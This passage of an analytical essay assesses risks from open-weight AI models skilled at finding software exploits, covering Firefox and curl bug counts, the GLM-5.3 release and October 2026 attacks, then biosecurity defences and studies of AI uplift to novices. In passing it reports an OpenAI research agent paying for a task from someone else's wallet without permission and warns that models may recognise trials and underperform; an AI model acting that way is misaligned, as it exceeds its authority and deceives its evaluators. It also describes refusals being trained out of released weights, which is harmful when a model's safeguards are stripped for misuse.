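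Those numbers are hard to compare with April's, which look much higher, because Mozilla has since changed how it lists bugs and how often it releases main versions. In April it grouped the bugs it had found itself, so 316 of them in Firefox 150 took up only three catalogue entries. It now publishes most such bugs separately, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, so the 167 entries should be compared with at least 316 bugs. Mozilla also now releases main versions about every two weeks instead of every four. Per week of development, Firefox 159 fixed about as many flaws as Firefox 150 had, though the release with 76 fixed perhaps half as many. After six months of intensive searching, there was no clear sign that Firefox was running out of flaws.

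Part of the reason is that the searchers kept getting better tools. InternetUA reports that OpenAI's new security model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 severe flaws in Firefox that Mozilla hadn't known about. It also showed that 30 known bugs were more serious than Mozilla had thought. In the Linux kernel, it built working exploits for 948 flaws, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol built them for 166 using the same harness. If stronger models keep finding flaws that weaker ones missed, defenders are still some way from finding them all.

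The risk from a model that has already been released, though, depends on how many flaws that model can still find. The hundreds of extra Linux exploits reflect GPT-6 Cyber's abilities, and we can infer little from them about what someone with an older model could do. Defenders can therefore make software safe from an old model long before they make it safe from every model.

The command-line program curl, which a vast number of devices use to transfer data, may be close to that point. Its maintainers had already tested it heavily before somebody scanned it with Mythos Preview. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says that the scan reported five vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. A tool from the security company AISLE later found six more, including the oldest ever found in curl, according to Fort,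 who works there and has an interest in the comparison. One scan that finds little evidently doesn't prove that a program is free of vulnerabilities, and an attacker with a better harness might get more out of the same model.

### When both sides search harder

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment can favour attackers at first and defenders later. They used software flaws as one of their examples.

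An attacker can use only the flaws that defenders have missed. If a program has N flaws, attackers find a share a of them and defenders independently find and fix a share b, the number left for attackers to use is:

N × a × (1 − b)

If software has 1,000 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 10% of them, attackers have 90 they can use. That number rises to 250 when each side finds 50%, then falls to 90 at 90% and about 10 at 99%. More searching mostly helps attackers at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws, but eventually defenders have already fixed nearly everything that attackers find.

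Mozilla's optimism amounts to a belief that Firefox has passed, or will soon pass, the halfway point. Lohn and Jackson, however, concluded that better tools for finding flaws could help attackers more than defenders. Both views can be right if the outcome depends on who maintains the software. A small company, for example, might lack the staff to check and repair what a model reports. If it still fixed only 10% of its flaws while attackers came to find 90%, attackers could use 810 of every 1,000 flaws, nine times as many as when both sides found 10%.

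The formula assumes that the two sides search independently and that every fix reaches users immediately. If both sides use the same model, their findings will overlap more than those of independent searches, which helps any defender who searches first. If users install fixes slowly, attackers can keep using flaws that defenders have already found.

### What an old model can still attack

By late 2027, someone using a saved copy of GLM-5.3 would probably find few usable flaws in the older code of an up-to-date browser or phone, because the product's maker will have searched that code many times with stronger models. The attacker might improve the copy with more training or a better harness, but the maker can also use newer models, and only the maker can remove the flaws.

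The same copy could still exploit new fixes. A model that can recognise a security fix and work out what was wrong doesn't lose that ability when Mozilla repairs a particular flaw. Each update in 2027 would bring changes it had never seen, and users would be exposed until the update reached them. Software makers can remove this danger by shortening the patch gap and changing their designs so that a single flaw is less useful. If they go on publishing fixes days before shipping them, an old model could remain a threat even to people who install every update promptly.

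People who don't install updates are at greater risk, and the risk grows over time. Anyone still using Firefox 158 lacks all 167 fixes in Firefox 159, and attackers can study each one. A year later, there may be thousands. The model hasn't improved, but its owner can give it many more fixes to study. Criminals were already exploiting some newly fixed flaws in the autumn of 2026, though that doesn't prove a model helped them.

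Patches for new software can also expose flaws in older versions that no longer receive updates. A maker that stops updating an old version usually keeps repairing the new one, and the two often share code, so an attacker can read the new fix and look for the same flaw in the old version. The industrial controllers and hospital machines that are hardest to patch often run unsupported software. As more fixes for newer versions are published, a released model may be more useful against these machines in its third year than in its first.

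Those earlier searches did not cover newly written software. If a program had 1,000 flaws that a particular model could find, and its maker removed a fifth of the remaining ones each month, about 69 would be left after a year, provided nobody changed the program in other ways. If programmers also introduced 20 new flaws a month, about 160 would be left, and the number would never fall below 100. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as programmers add it. If such scans caught nine in ten of the example program's new flaws before release, the number left would eventually fall to about 10.

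Even a small developer can run GLM-5.3 on new code before publishing it, which is one of the benefits of releasing the model openly. But many won't, and AI is helping people write far more software. Mozilla warns that AI-written programs could become too complicated for people to understand, with new flaws appearing as fast as people can find them. In that case, there would always be flaws for an old model to exploit, mostly in programs whose developers never checked them.

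## What happened after a model skilled at hacking was released openly?

GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model that could build exploits nearly as well as Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic limited to trusted defenders in April 2026. In the months between the two releases, people predicted what would happen once criminals could download such a model. By early December, GLM-5.3 had been available for about three months. Most of the companies that help hacking victims had seen a rise in attacks, but there was very little public evidence connecting the rise to GLM-5.3.

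### What people expected

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it warned that similar capabilities would soon spread, with potentially severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. On 9 April the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the model would give attackers zero-day exploits for essentially all software, causing chaos. The next day Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Lambert (2026) later collected these statements in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* to check whether people had exaggerated the danger.

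Fortune (2026) reported in April that some analysts saw limited releases like Anthropic's as a way to create hype, though most agreed that AI hacking had reached a dangerous point.

Converge Digest (2026) reported that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, forecast in June that advanced hacking capabilities could reach open-weight models in seven to ten months. They did so in less than three months.

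About a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.2, Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the danger had already arrived. Until then, he wrote, hackers who wanted a capable AI agent had to use a closed model, which meant setting up fake accounts and leaving a record of every target and technique on the provider's servers. With GLM-5.2, they could train away the refusals and run the model on eight data-centre chips "in a warehouse somewhere". Saxe expected an underground market in access to such models, and thought attackers would probably learn to automate their work with agents before the end of the year.

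He did not conclude that governments should restrict closed models. He thought the June shutdown of Anthropic's models had taken away a tool defenders needed. He also noted that defenders had so far fixed flaws much faster than attackers had exploited new ones.

By August the argument was about whether attackers or defenders would gain more from open models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that had tested GLM-5.2, called that overstated. He said companies shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports both views.

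### What two weeks could achieve

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. According to Axios, Z.ai also said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity. The company offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

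The delay gave Z.ai's partners time to report the worst flaws and start on fixes, and it gave everyone else a warning. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gave a less alarming assessment, citing July tests in which Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. But GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3 on that benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, so the comparison was not very reassuring.

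Two weeks was far too short to repair most of what such a model can find. According to Aspen Digital, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects in the spring and reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers. By 22 May, 45 days after the Mythos announcement, they had fixed 75. At that pace, they would fix about 23 in two weeks. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Even after maintainers write a fix, users stay exposed until it reaches them.

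Z.ai also could not make the safeguards last. It acknowledged that it could not control how people altered or used the model after publication. Around the end of August it published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version, and by early September people could download the full model too. A group called DeAlignAI removed Flash's refusals and reported that its version refused none of the 320 harmful requests in a standard test. In *a year to fix security*, jyn puts the cost of hardware to run Flash at $5,000 to $15,000. Flash had no published hacking scores, but jyn guesses that it would do about as well as the full model or slightly worse.

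### The October flaws

At first little seemed to change. Arghire (2026) reports in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* that attackers exploited a critical flaw in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage code, one day after its disclosure. That speed fits with attackers using AI but doesn't prove it, because skilled hackers sometimes worked that fast before.

In October software makers disclosed so many serious flaws that people in the industry began calling it "Black October". GitLab had to fix two flaws with the maximum severity score within about ten days (eSecurity Planet, *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*, 2026). The later one affected versions going back 12 years. An attacker tried to use a maximum-severity flaw against the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, an operating system. Its maintainers rebuilt the server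 and found that updating GitLab alone had not fixed the flaw, which was in Ruby, the programming language GitLab uses (The Hacker News, *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw*, 2026). These reports do not show that the attacker used an AI model.

The biggest scare concerned PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 20 October a forum post revealed that researchers were about to disclose two critical flaws in it. PHP's developers brought the fix forward by a day, to 21 October, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026).

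There is good evidence about AI in this case, and it points to defenders using closed models. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found the flaws separately, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. A third company, Chainguard, found the same problem by asking a frontier model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". Human auditors had noticed one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers set it aside because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

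*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Amazon's report of attacks using the flaws since 17 October, four days before the fix. Nobody seems to have established whether those attackers used an open model, a closed one or no model at all.

Many sites shut down or stopped accepting posts until they could install the update, and several European governments took websites offline. The Internet Archive came under attack. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP, and tested the fixes with simulated attacks run by models on their own machines. Those models were presumably open-weight, so this was one of the few episodes in October where such models had a clear role, in this case for defence.

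The official fix covered only the four versions of PHP that still get updates. Of the roughly 1.5 million internet-facing machines that reported their PHP version, 59% reported an older one. The count relies on these reports and doesn't show how many of the machines attackers could break into.

Known attacks were much rarer than feared. By 29 October the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful ones (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). One team of analysts spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work (Sabin, 2026, *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*). But some of the attacks were serious. On 28 October Palo Alto Networks confirmed that attackers were using the flaws against its firewalls, which are meant to keep intruders out of networks.

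### Which models attackers used

In the most serious PHP campaign to become public, an apparently Chinese attacker broke into 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, then concentrated on three in an environment affiliated with the US government. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker's infrastructure contained Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and a hacking platform set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, though the style of about 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped.

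So this attacker had access to both closed and open-weight models, but Dream doesn't list GLM-5.3 among them. People can also use DeepSeek and Kimi through their developers' own services, so the attacker's access to them doesn't show that the published weights were needed.

A larger operation relied on AI agents far more heavily. Between 24 September and 14 October, somebody ran 66 attacks from one server and got some level of access in 48 of them. The targets included Vietnam's defence ministry and Indonesia's intelligence agency. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* attributes the operation to a Chinese-speaking criminal who was after money, and reports no sign of state sponsorship.

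This attacker paid for AI through six subscription accounts and 16 accounts on the coding service CodeBuddy. They may have used an open-weight model through a hosting company, but they evidently did not rely on a private copy. According to VULONE, the billing records behind those accounts are the best way to identify the attacker. Saxe thought hackers would avoid this risk by running GLM-5.2 themselves.

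Some of the month's incidents involved no attacker, only closed models that acted without permission while working for the companies that built them. In *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, Lake (2026) describes how one of OpenAI's research agents paid for a coding task with nearly worthless cryptocurrency from somebody else's wallet. Lake attributes other incidents to human error. Early reports did not show that AI played a part in the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, though people often mention it as part of Black October. Cryptocurrency companies suffered enormous thefts long before AI could hack.

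*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is the widest record, listing 289 published cases since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly seem to have done so. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack in 79 of the 177 cases from 2026 (up to 17 November), compared with 13 of 80 in 2025. So agents are carrying out more of the steps in attacks, or at least investigators are reporting it more often.

But only 119 of the 289 cases name the model, and those cases are probably not representative. Anthropic can find attacks in its own records and publish what it learned, but nobody has such records for a privately run copy of GLM-5.3. Even a careful list compiled from published reports will therefore tend to miss attacks that used open models.

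### Too many victims to help

Reuters surveyed 16 companies that investigate breaches, sell security technology or insure against attacks. Most reported a large rise in October, and many put it between 30% and 100%. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) includes the results, some of which are below.

| Company | Incidents in October 2026 |
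|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many as in October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than twice its average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Up 72% on October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but severe incidents stayed level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% |
| Sophos | No change, though billable hours rose 23% |
| Huntress | No change |

Rapid7, Sophos and Huntress sell protection against hackers and benefit when people are worried, so their answers are more persuasive than they would otherwise be. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told Reuters that he was wary of the story that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. The increase he saw was in minor intrusions and continued a rise that had lasted all year.

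Still, help was scarce. On 29 October Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. A victim that can't get help will probably take longer to remove the intruder and restore its systems, so the same attack does more damage when responders are busy. The criminals also struggled to keep up. When one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and would be in touch when it had capacity.

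The strain continued into December. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports a warning from Palo Alto Networks' researchers that security teams would have to reorganise to handle the workload. Some defenders had told Sabin in October that they expected the fight to last 12 to 18 months.

### An acceleration or a step change?

In early October, before the PHP scare, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, used GLM-5.3 to test the warnings made in April. By his account, GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little sign that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". Attacks would have increased, but the result would have looked "more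 like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

Lambert partly reconsidered on 30 October. He still largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain their software. He gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He also noted that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for instance, does nothing until somebody visits the attacker's web page. Lambert took the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working.

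In the September essay, jyn was much more worried, mainly about whether fixes would be installed. Frontier models can find flaws cheaply and help write the patches, but a Linux patch doesn't help a power company running Windows Server 2012. jyn expects that by September 2027 an open GLM model will match GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, and that the risk of attacks on infrastructure will then be high.

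Anthropic published its own warning about GLM-5.3 in late September, with similar conclusions. In a note added on 30 September, jyn pointed out that Anthropic has a financial reason to discourage people from using open models, but thought the company was right in this case. Neither jyn nor Saxe wanted to respond by keeping the best closed models from defenders. And jyn thought that banning downloads of Flash would achieve little, because copies would reappear on file-sharing sites and another laboratory would eventually publish an equally capable model.

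The evidence for Lambert's "acceleration" is much better than the evidence for his "fine". GLM-5.3 appeared about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had published Mythos in April, attackers would have had that level of ability roughly five months sooner, which is fairly described as acceleration. Whether those five months would have been fine depends on how much harm people could have done with the model in April, and the calm of September is little evidence of that.

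This is because defenders had meanwhile used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software, as Mozilla did in Firefox. If repairs make the harm a model can do fall by half every six months, as in the earlier examples, five months of repairs before the release would cut it to 56% of what it was in April. The actual rate is unknown, but GLM-5.3's first users faced better-defended software than users of an open Mythos would have faced in the spring.

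PHP gives reason to doubt the value of that head start, since the months before GLM-5.3's release achieved nothing for it. One of the flaws was 14 years old, in one of the most widely used programming languages in the world, and defenders with closed models took until October to deal with it. If Mythos had been open in April, attackers might have found the flaws that spring. But PHP's own volunteers could also have looked for them without waiting for Anthropic or OpenAI to give them access, and there is no way of knowing who would have found them first.

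### How much the first three months can show

The rise in attacks is also weak evidence that releasing GLM-5.3 did great harm. It came a month or two after the release, but other changes around that time could also have contributed. Companies were using closed models to find flaws, and each disclosure gave attackers something to study. Ransomware gangs had returned from their usual summer lull. Free software for running AI agents had improved, and it works with closed models as well as open ones. In the week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, before anyone could download it, researchers reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source agents.

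However, the lack of major attacks traced to GLM-5.3 is only partly reassuring, because investigators often find attacks late or by luck. As of 21 October, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had seen no attacks using the PHP flaws, though Amazon's records showed them from the 17th. In the campaign that Dream uncovered, the attacker only installed a way back into most of the firewalls, so any damage there is still to come. VULONE learned of the 66 attacks only because the attacker had left the server's files open to the internet. A more careful attacker with a private copy of GLM-5.3 might have carried out the same attacks undetected.

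Suppose attackers had used GLM-5.3 at a steady rate since the beginning of September, and their attacks took six months on average to become public, with the same chance of discovery every month. By early December, only about a fifth of those attacks would be known. The six-month average is a guess, but with any delay of about that length, most of the attacks would still be unknown after three months.

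Waiting longer won't give a clear answer either. Once Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, attackers could have done as much with that model, so GLM-5.3's release probably adds little to the harm they do after that date. That leaves only about two months in which GLM-5.3 gave people something they couldn't get from another open model. In 2027, investigators may still discover attacks from those two months, but they will seldom be able to tell which model the attackers used.

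Nobody can score Wiblin's or Mowshowitz's predictions, because they were about criminals getting Mythos in April, and that didn't happen. Brockman expected attacks to accelerate, and at most companies they did, though he has no proof that open models were the reason. Saxe was right that agents would soon run long attacks, but in the best-documented case the attacker was still paying for subscriptions. Lambert's prediction that current open models would not cripple infrastructure was still correct in early December.

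Some forecasts run longer, until about October 2027. Mowshowitz reports that many people at a small conference in mid-October 2026 predicted that AI would make the internet a severely hostile place within six to twelve months, and jyn gave defenders a year to fix their systems.

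## What protects people where there is nothing to patch?

When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, exploits for that flaw stop working on every computer that installs the update. Nobody can update human bodies this way. A virus that can infect people in 2026 will still be able to infect them in 2036 unless they have become immune, and people become immune one at a time, by catching the disease or getting a vaccine.

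People can lose that protection too. By the early 1980s countries had stopped vaccinating the public against smallpox, because the disease no longer existed outside laboratories. Most people now alive have never had the vaccine, so the world is more vulnerable to smallpox than it was in 1970.

Knowledge of how to make a known pathogen stays useful for as long as people are susceptible to it. If a released model can guide a beginner through the work, its explanation stays correct even after a later model explains it better. In the formula for added harm, d is close to zero unless people build other defences, so the added harm depends almost entirely on the replacement time, L.

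### Defences that stand in for a patch

Five defences could do some of the work of a patch. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Defence | Position in late 2026 | Time to put in place | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Voluntary for most American buyers, with a rule for federally funded ones on the way | 1 to 4 years | Private buyers and other countries |
| Disease surveillance | Many countries test sewage, mostly for viruses they already know | Months to add a test, years to build a network | Unfamiliar pathogens, and places that take no samples |
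| Stockpiled masks and respirators | Mainly for health workers | 1 to 2 years, if governments pay | People who keep power, water and food supplies going |
| Faster vaccines | A goal of 100 days, against 326 for COVID-19 | 100 days at best for the first doses, then a year or more | Trials, factories and people's willingness |
| Cleaner indoor air | Mostly voluntary standards | Weeks for portable filters, decades for all buildings | Few owners have to pay for it |

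Screening is the only one of the five that could stop an attacker before anyone falls ill. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes this screening compulsory for some buyers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. The policy also covers benchtop machines that print DNA in the laboratory, which will have to block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

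The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to bear the cost. In a Chinese account of *Science* magazine's coverage, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) adds that the policy applies only in the United States, leaves out machines already in use, and gives the government's standards institute a lot of work without a guaranteed budget.

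Congress could close the domestic gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and American DNA manufacturers in asking for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NTI hopes Congress will act early in 2027 and give the department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, the rules would arrive in 2028.

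Other countries will take longer. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may start screening to keep selling to Americans. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, set a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both their orders and their customers by 2030. Up to a fifth of suppliers might still not do both, so Monrad et al. also want it to be hard for an attacker to tell which ones those are.

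Biosecurity screening software can at least be patched. After researchers found that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software no longer recognised them, its makers issued fixes. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four of the repaired programs against a harder version of the problem. Two handled it without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two, but Horvitz still thinks defenders urgently need other methods.

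The other four defences limit an outbreak that has already begun. Surveillance gives people more time to respond, but a sewage test for known viruses can miss a new one. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) examines where America's biological monitoring failed during COVID-19 and recommends a system that runs all the time rather than one that officials assemble in an emergency.

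Masks work against any airborne disease, including one that nobody has identified yet. When COVID-19 reached the United States, the national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, and officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year. Buying more is simple, but masks deteriorate in storage and politicians lose interest between pandemics.

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments endorsed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for emergency use within 100 days of recognising a new threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genome was published, and health services then took most of another year to give half the world's people a first dose. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been quickest to develop.

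Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. If infections double every five days, one infection becomes about a million by day 100. If masks and cleaner air slow the doubling time to ten days, one infection becomes about a thousand, and a vaccine that arrives on day 100 can still prevent far more infections.

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove or disable airborne viruses. In 2023 ASHRAE, the American body that sets ventilation standards, published a standard for reducing airborne infection, but building owners have to follow it only where a law or contract adopts it. A school can put a portable filter in each classroom within weeks, but refitting most of a country's buildings would take decades, and the owner who pays for the work gets only a small part of the benefit.

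A lag of months is too short to put most of these protections in place. In six months a government could order masks, buy portable filters and add a test at sewage sites it already samples, but it couldn't build a national monitoring network or get a screening law through Congress and into force. If open models stay six months behind, the ones available when the American screening policy takes full effect will match closed models from the spring of 2027, which nobody has released yet.

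So governments have to start on the slow defences before they know whether models are dangerous enough to justify them. Starting early is easier to argue for because four of the five would also save lives in a natural pandemic. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University makes this point in the *Science* coverage, where she calls screening one tool among many and asks for more money for vaccines and hospitals.

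### How much models help a beginner

The case for hurrying depends partly on how much models help people. They help a lot with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026) gave eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer tasks to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use leading models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

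Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four question sets that had comparable expert results. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small. Ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 did the programming tasks.

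The benefit nearly disappeared in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, with no training except in safety, on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use the leading models with their outer safety filters switched off, and the other half could use only the internet.

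Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models helped people get further before they failed, and a larger share of the group with models succeeded on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

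So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling in the success rate. Nine beginners did complete the core tasks in eight weeks without human help, so the practical barrier isn't absolute. But they worked openly in a fully equipped laboratory with a stock of materials. A criminal would first have to obtain the laboratory and materials, and find a way to keep the work hidden.

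Planning an attack falls between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked people without specialist training to play an attacker and write plans, using either a model or an ordinary search engine. One group planned without a model first, then revised the plan with one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tools each person had used. Some of the plans written with a model received ratings equivalent to an expert's instruction, but the study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, not biological ones. Most of the team worked at Amazon, which develops models, and the study tested models before their release.

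Two reviews describe the same pattern. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that models already help a great deal with information, but that their effect on a whole operation is low and uncertain. It warns that newer models may recognise a trial and perform worse in it, which would make them look safer than they are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can tell a good answer from a bad one. If so, trials with beginners may miss the people who gain the most.

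History supports the view that practical skill is the main obstacle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody.

Still, help with one step increases the danger even when another step remains the bottleneck. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of making a workable plan and a 5% chance of then carrying out the laboratory work, so the whole attempt succeeds 1% of the time. A model that raises the first chance to 80% without changing the second makes success four times as likely, at 4%. Both sides of the argument could accept these numbers, one stressing the fourfold increase and the other the 96% of attempts that still fail.

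Both trials with beginners used closed models from 2025, and the best open models have since passed them. GLM-5.2, for instance, matches a closed model from December 2025 in general ability. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared 13 open-weight models, including its own, on questions about practical laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts worry about. Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and no false ones. The 13 models scored from 48% to 61%. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field.

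The models also seldom refuse to answer. On a separate test of advanced biology, Reflection AI's Beam refused 4.9% of the questions, the second-highest rate of the 13 models. Most of those questions are presumably harmless, so the test doesn't show how the models respond to an obviously dangerous request. In any case, anyone can train the refusals away.

Beam had the highest score on the pathogen questions. Reflection AI nevertheless rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited" because comparable open models already existed. GLM-5.2 was only 0.3 points behind. Each developer can make the same argument about its own model, which raises the baseline for the next one, and the public ends up with 13 models that answer such questions better than most specialists.

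### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In 2025 the major developers added safeguards to some closed models after tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Those developers can let a model learn virology, then block certain answers and watch for suspicious users. Pan and Cheng (2025) point out in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that a developer that publishes the weights can't do this for copies on other people's hardware. What the model knows therefore matters more in an open release.

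*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a developer could keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of a model by filtering its training text. It compared several models trained from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small model checked the documents flagged in the final phase and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

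The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests, but on one version of the dangerous biology test they did no better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on 300 million tokens of scientific text about it. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid those later safeguards but did not affect the filtered models, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

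The result is impressive, but the scale was small. The models had 6.9 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as GLM-5.2, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that a determined attacker could continue for longer. They think the attacker would have more trouble getting suitable text. Even the harmless text and questions the researchers used had cost somebody else more than $200,000 to prepare.

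The main weakness of a filtered model is that it can still use information it is given, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave one a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal response to dangerous topics, prevented this, but combining passages with retraining defeated every defence they tried. They note that someone with a search tool good enough to find the right passage could read it without a model's help. That is only partly reassuring, because a beginner may need a model to explain a specialist's paper.

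Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training text leaves a gap in its knowledge that is harder to undo than a trained refusal. But anyone who filled the gap could publish the result for everyone else. Filtering also protects people only if every equally capable open model has been filtered too. Reflection AI removed duplicates, explicit material and personal data from Beam's training text, but left filters for particular dangers to future versions. Even if every other developer adopted strict filtering, people seeking information about pathogens could still use Beam.

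Filtering language models would also do nothing about specialised tools that work directly with proteins and genes. According to the summary of the 2026 safety report, 23% of the best such tools have high potential for misuse, and more than three fifths of those are fully open. Researchers surveyed 375 tools and found that only 3% had any safeguards. These tools take more expertise to use than a chatbot does, which limits who can misuse them, at least until chatbots get good at running them.

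### Would a small attack come first?

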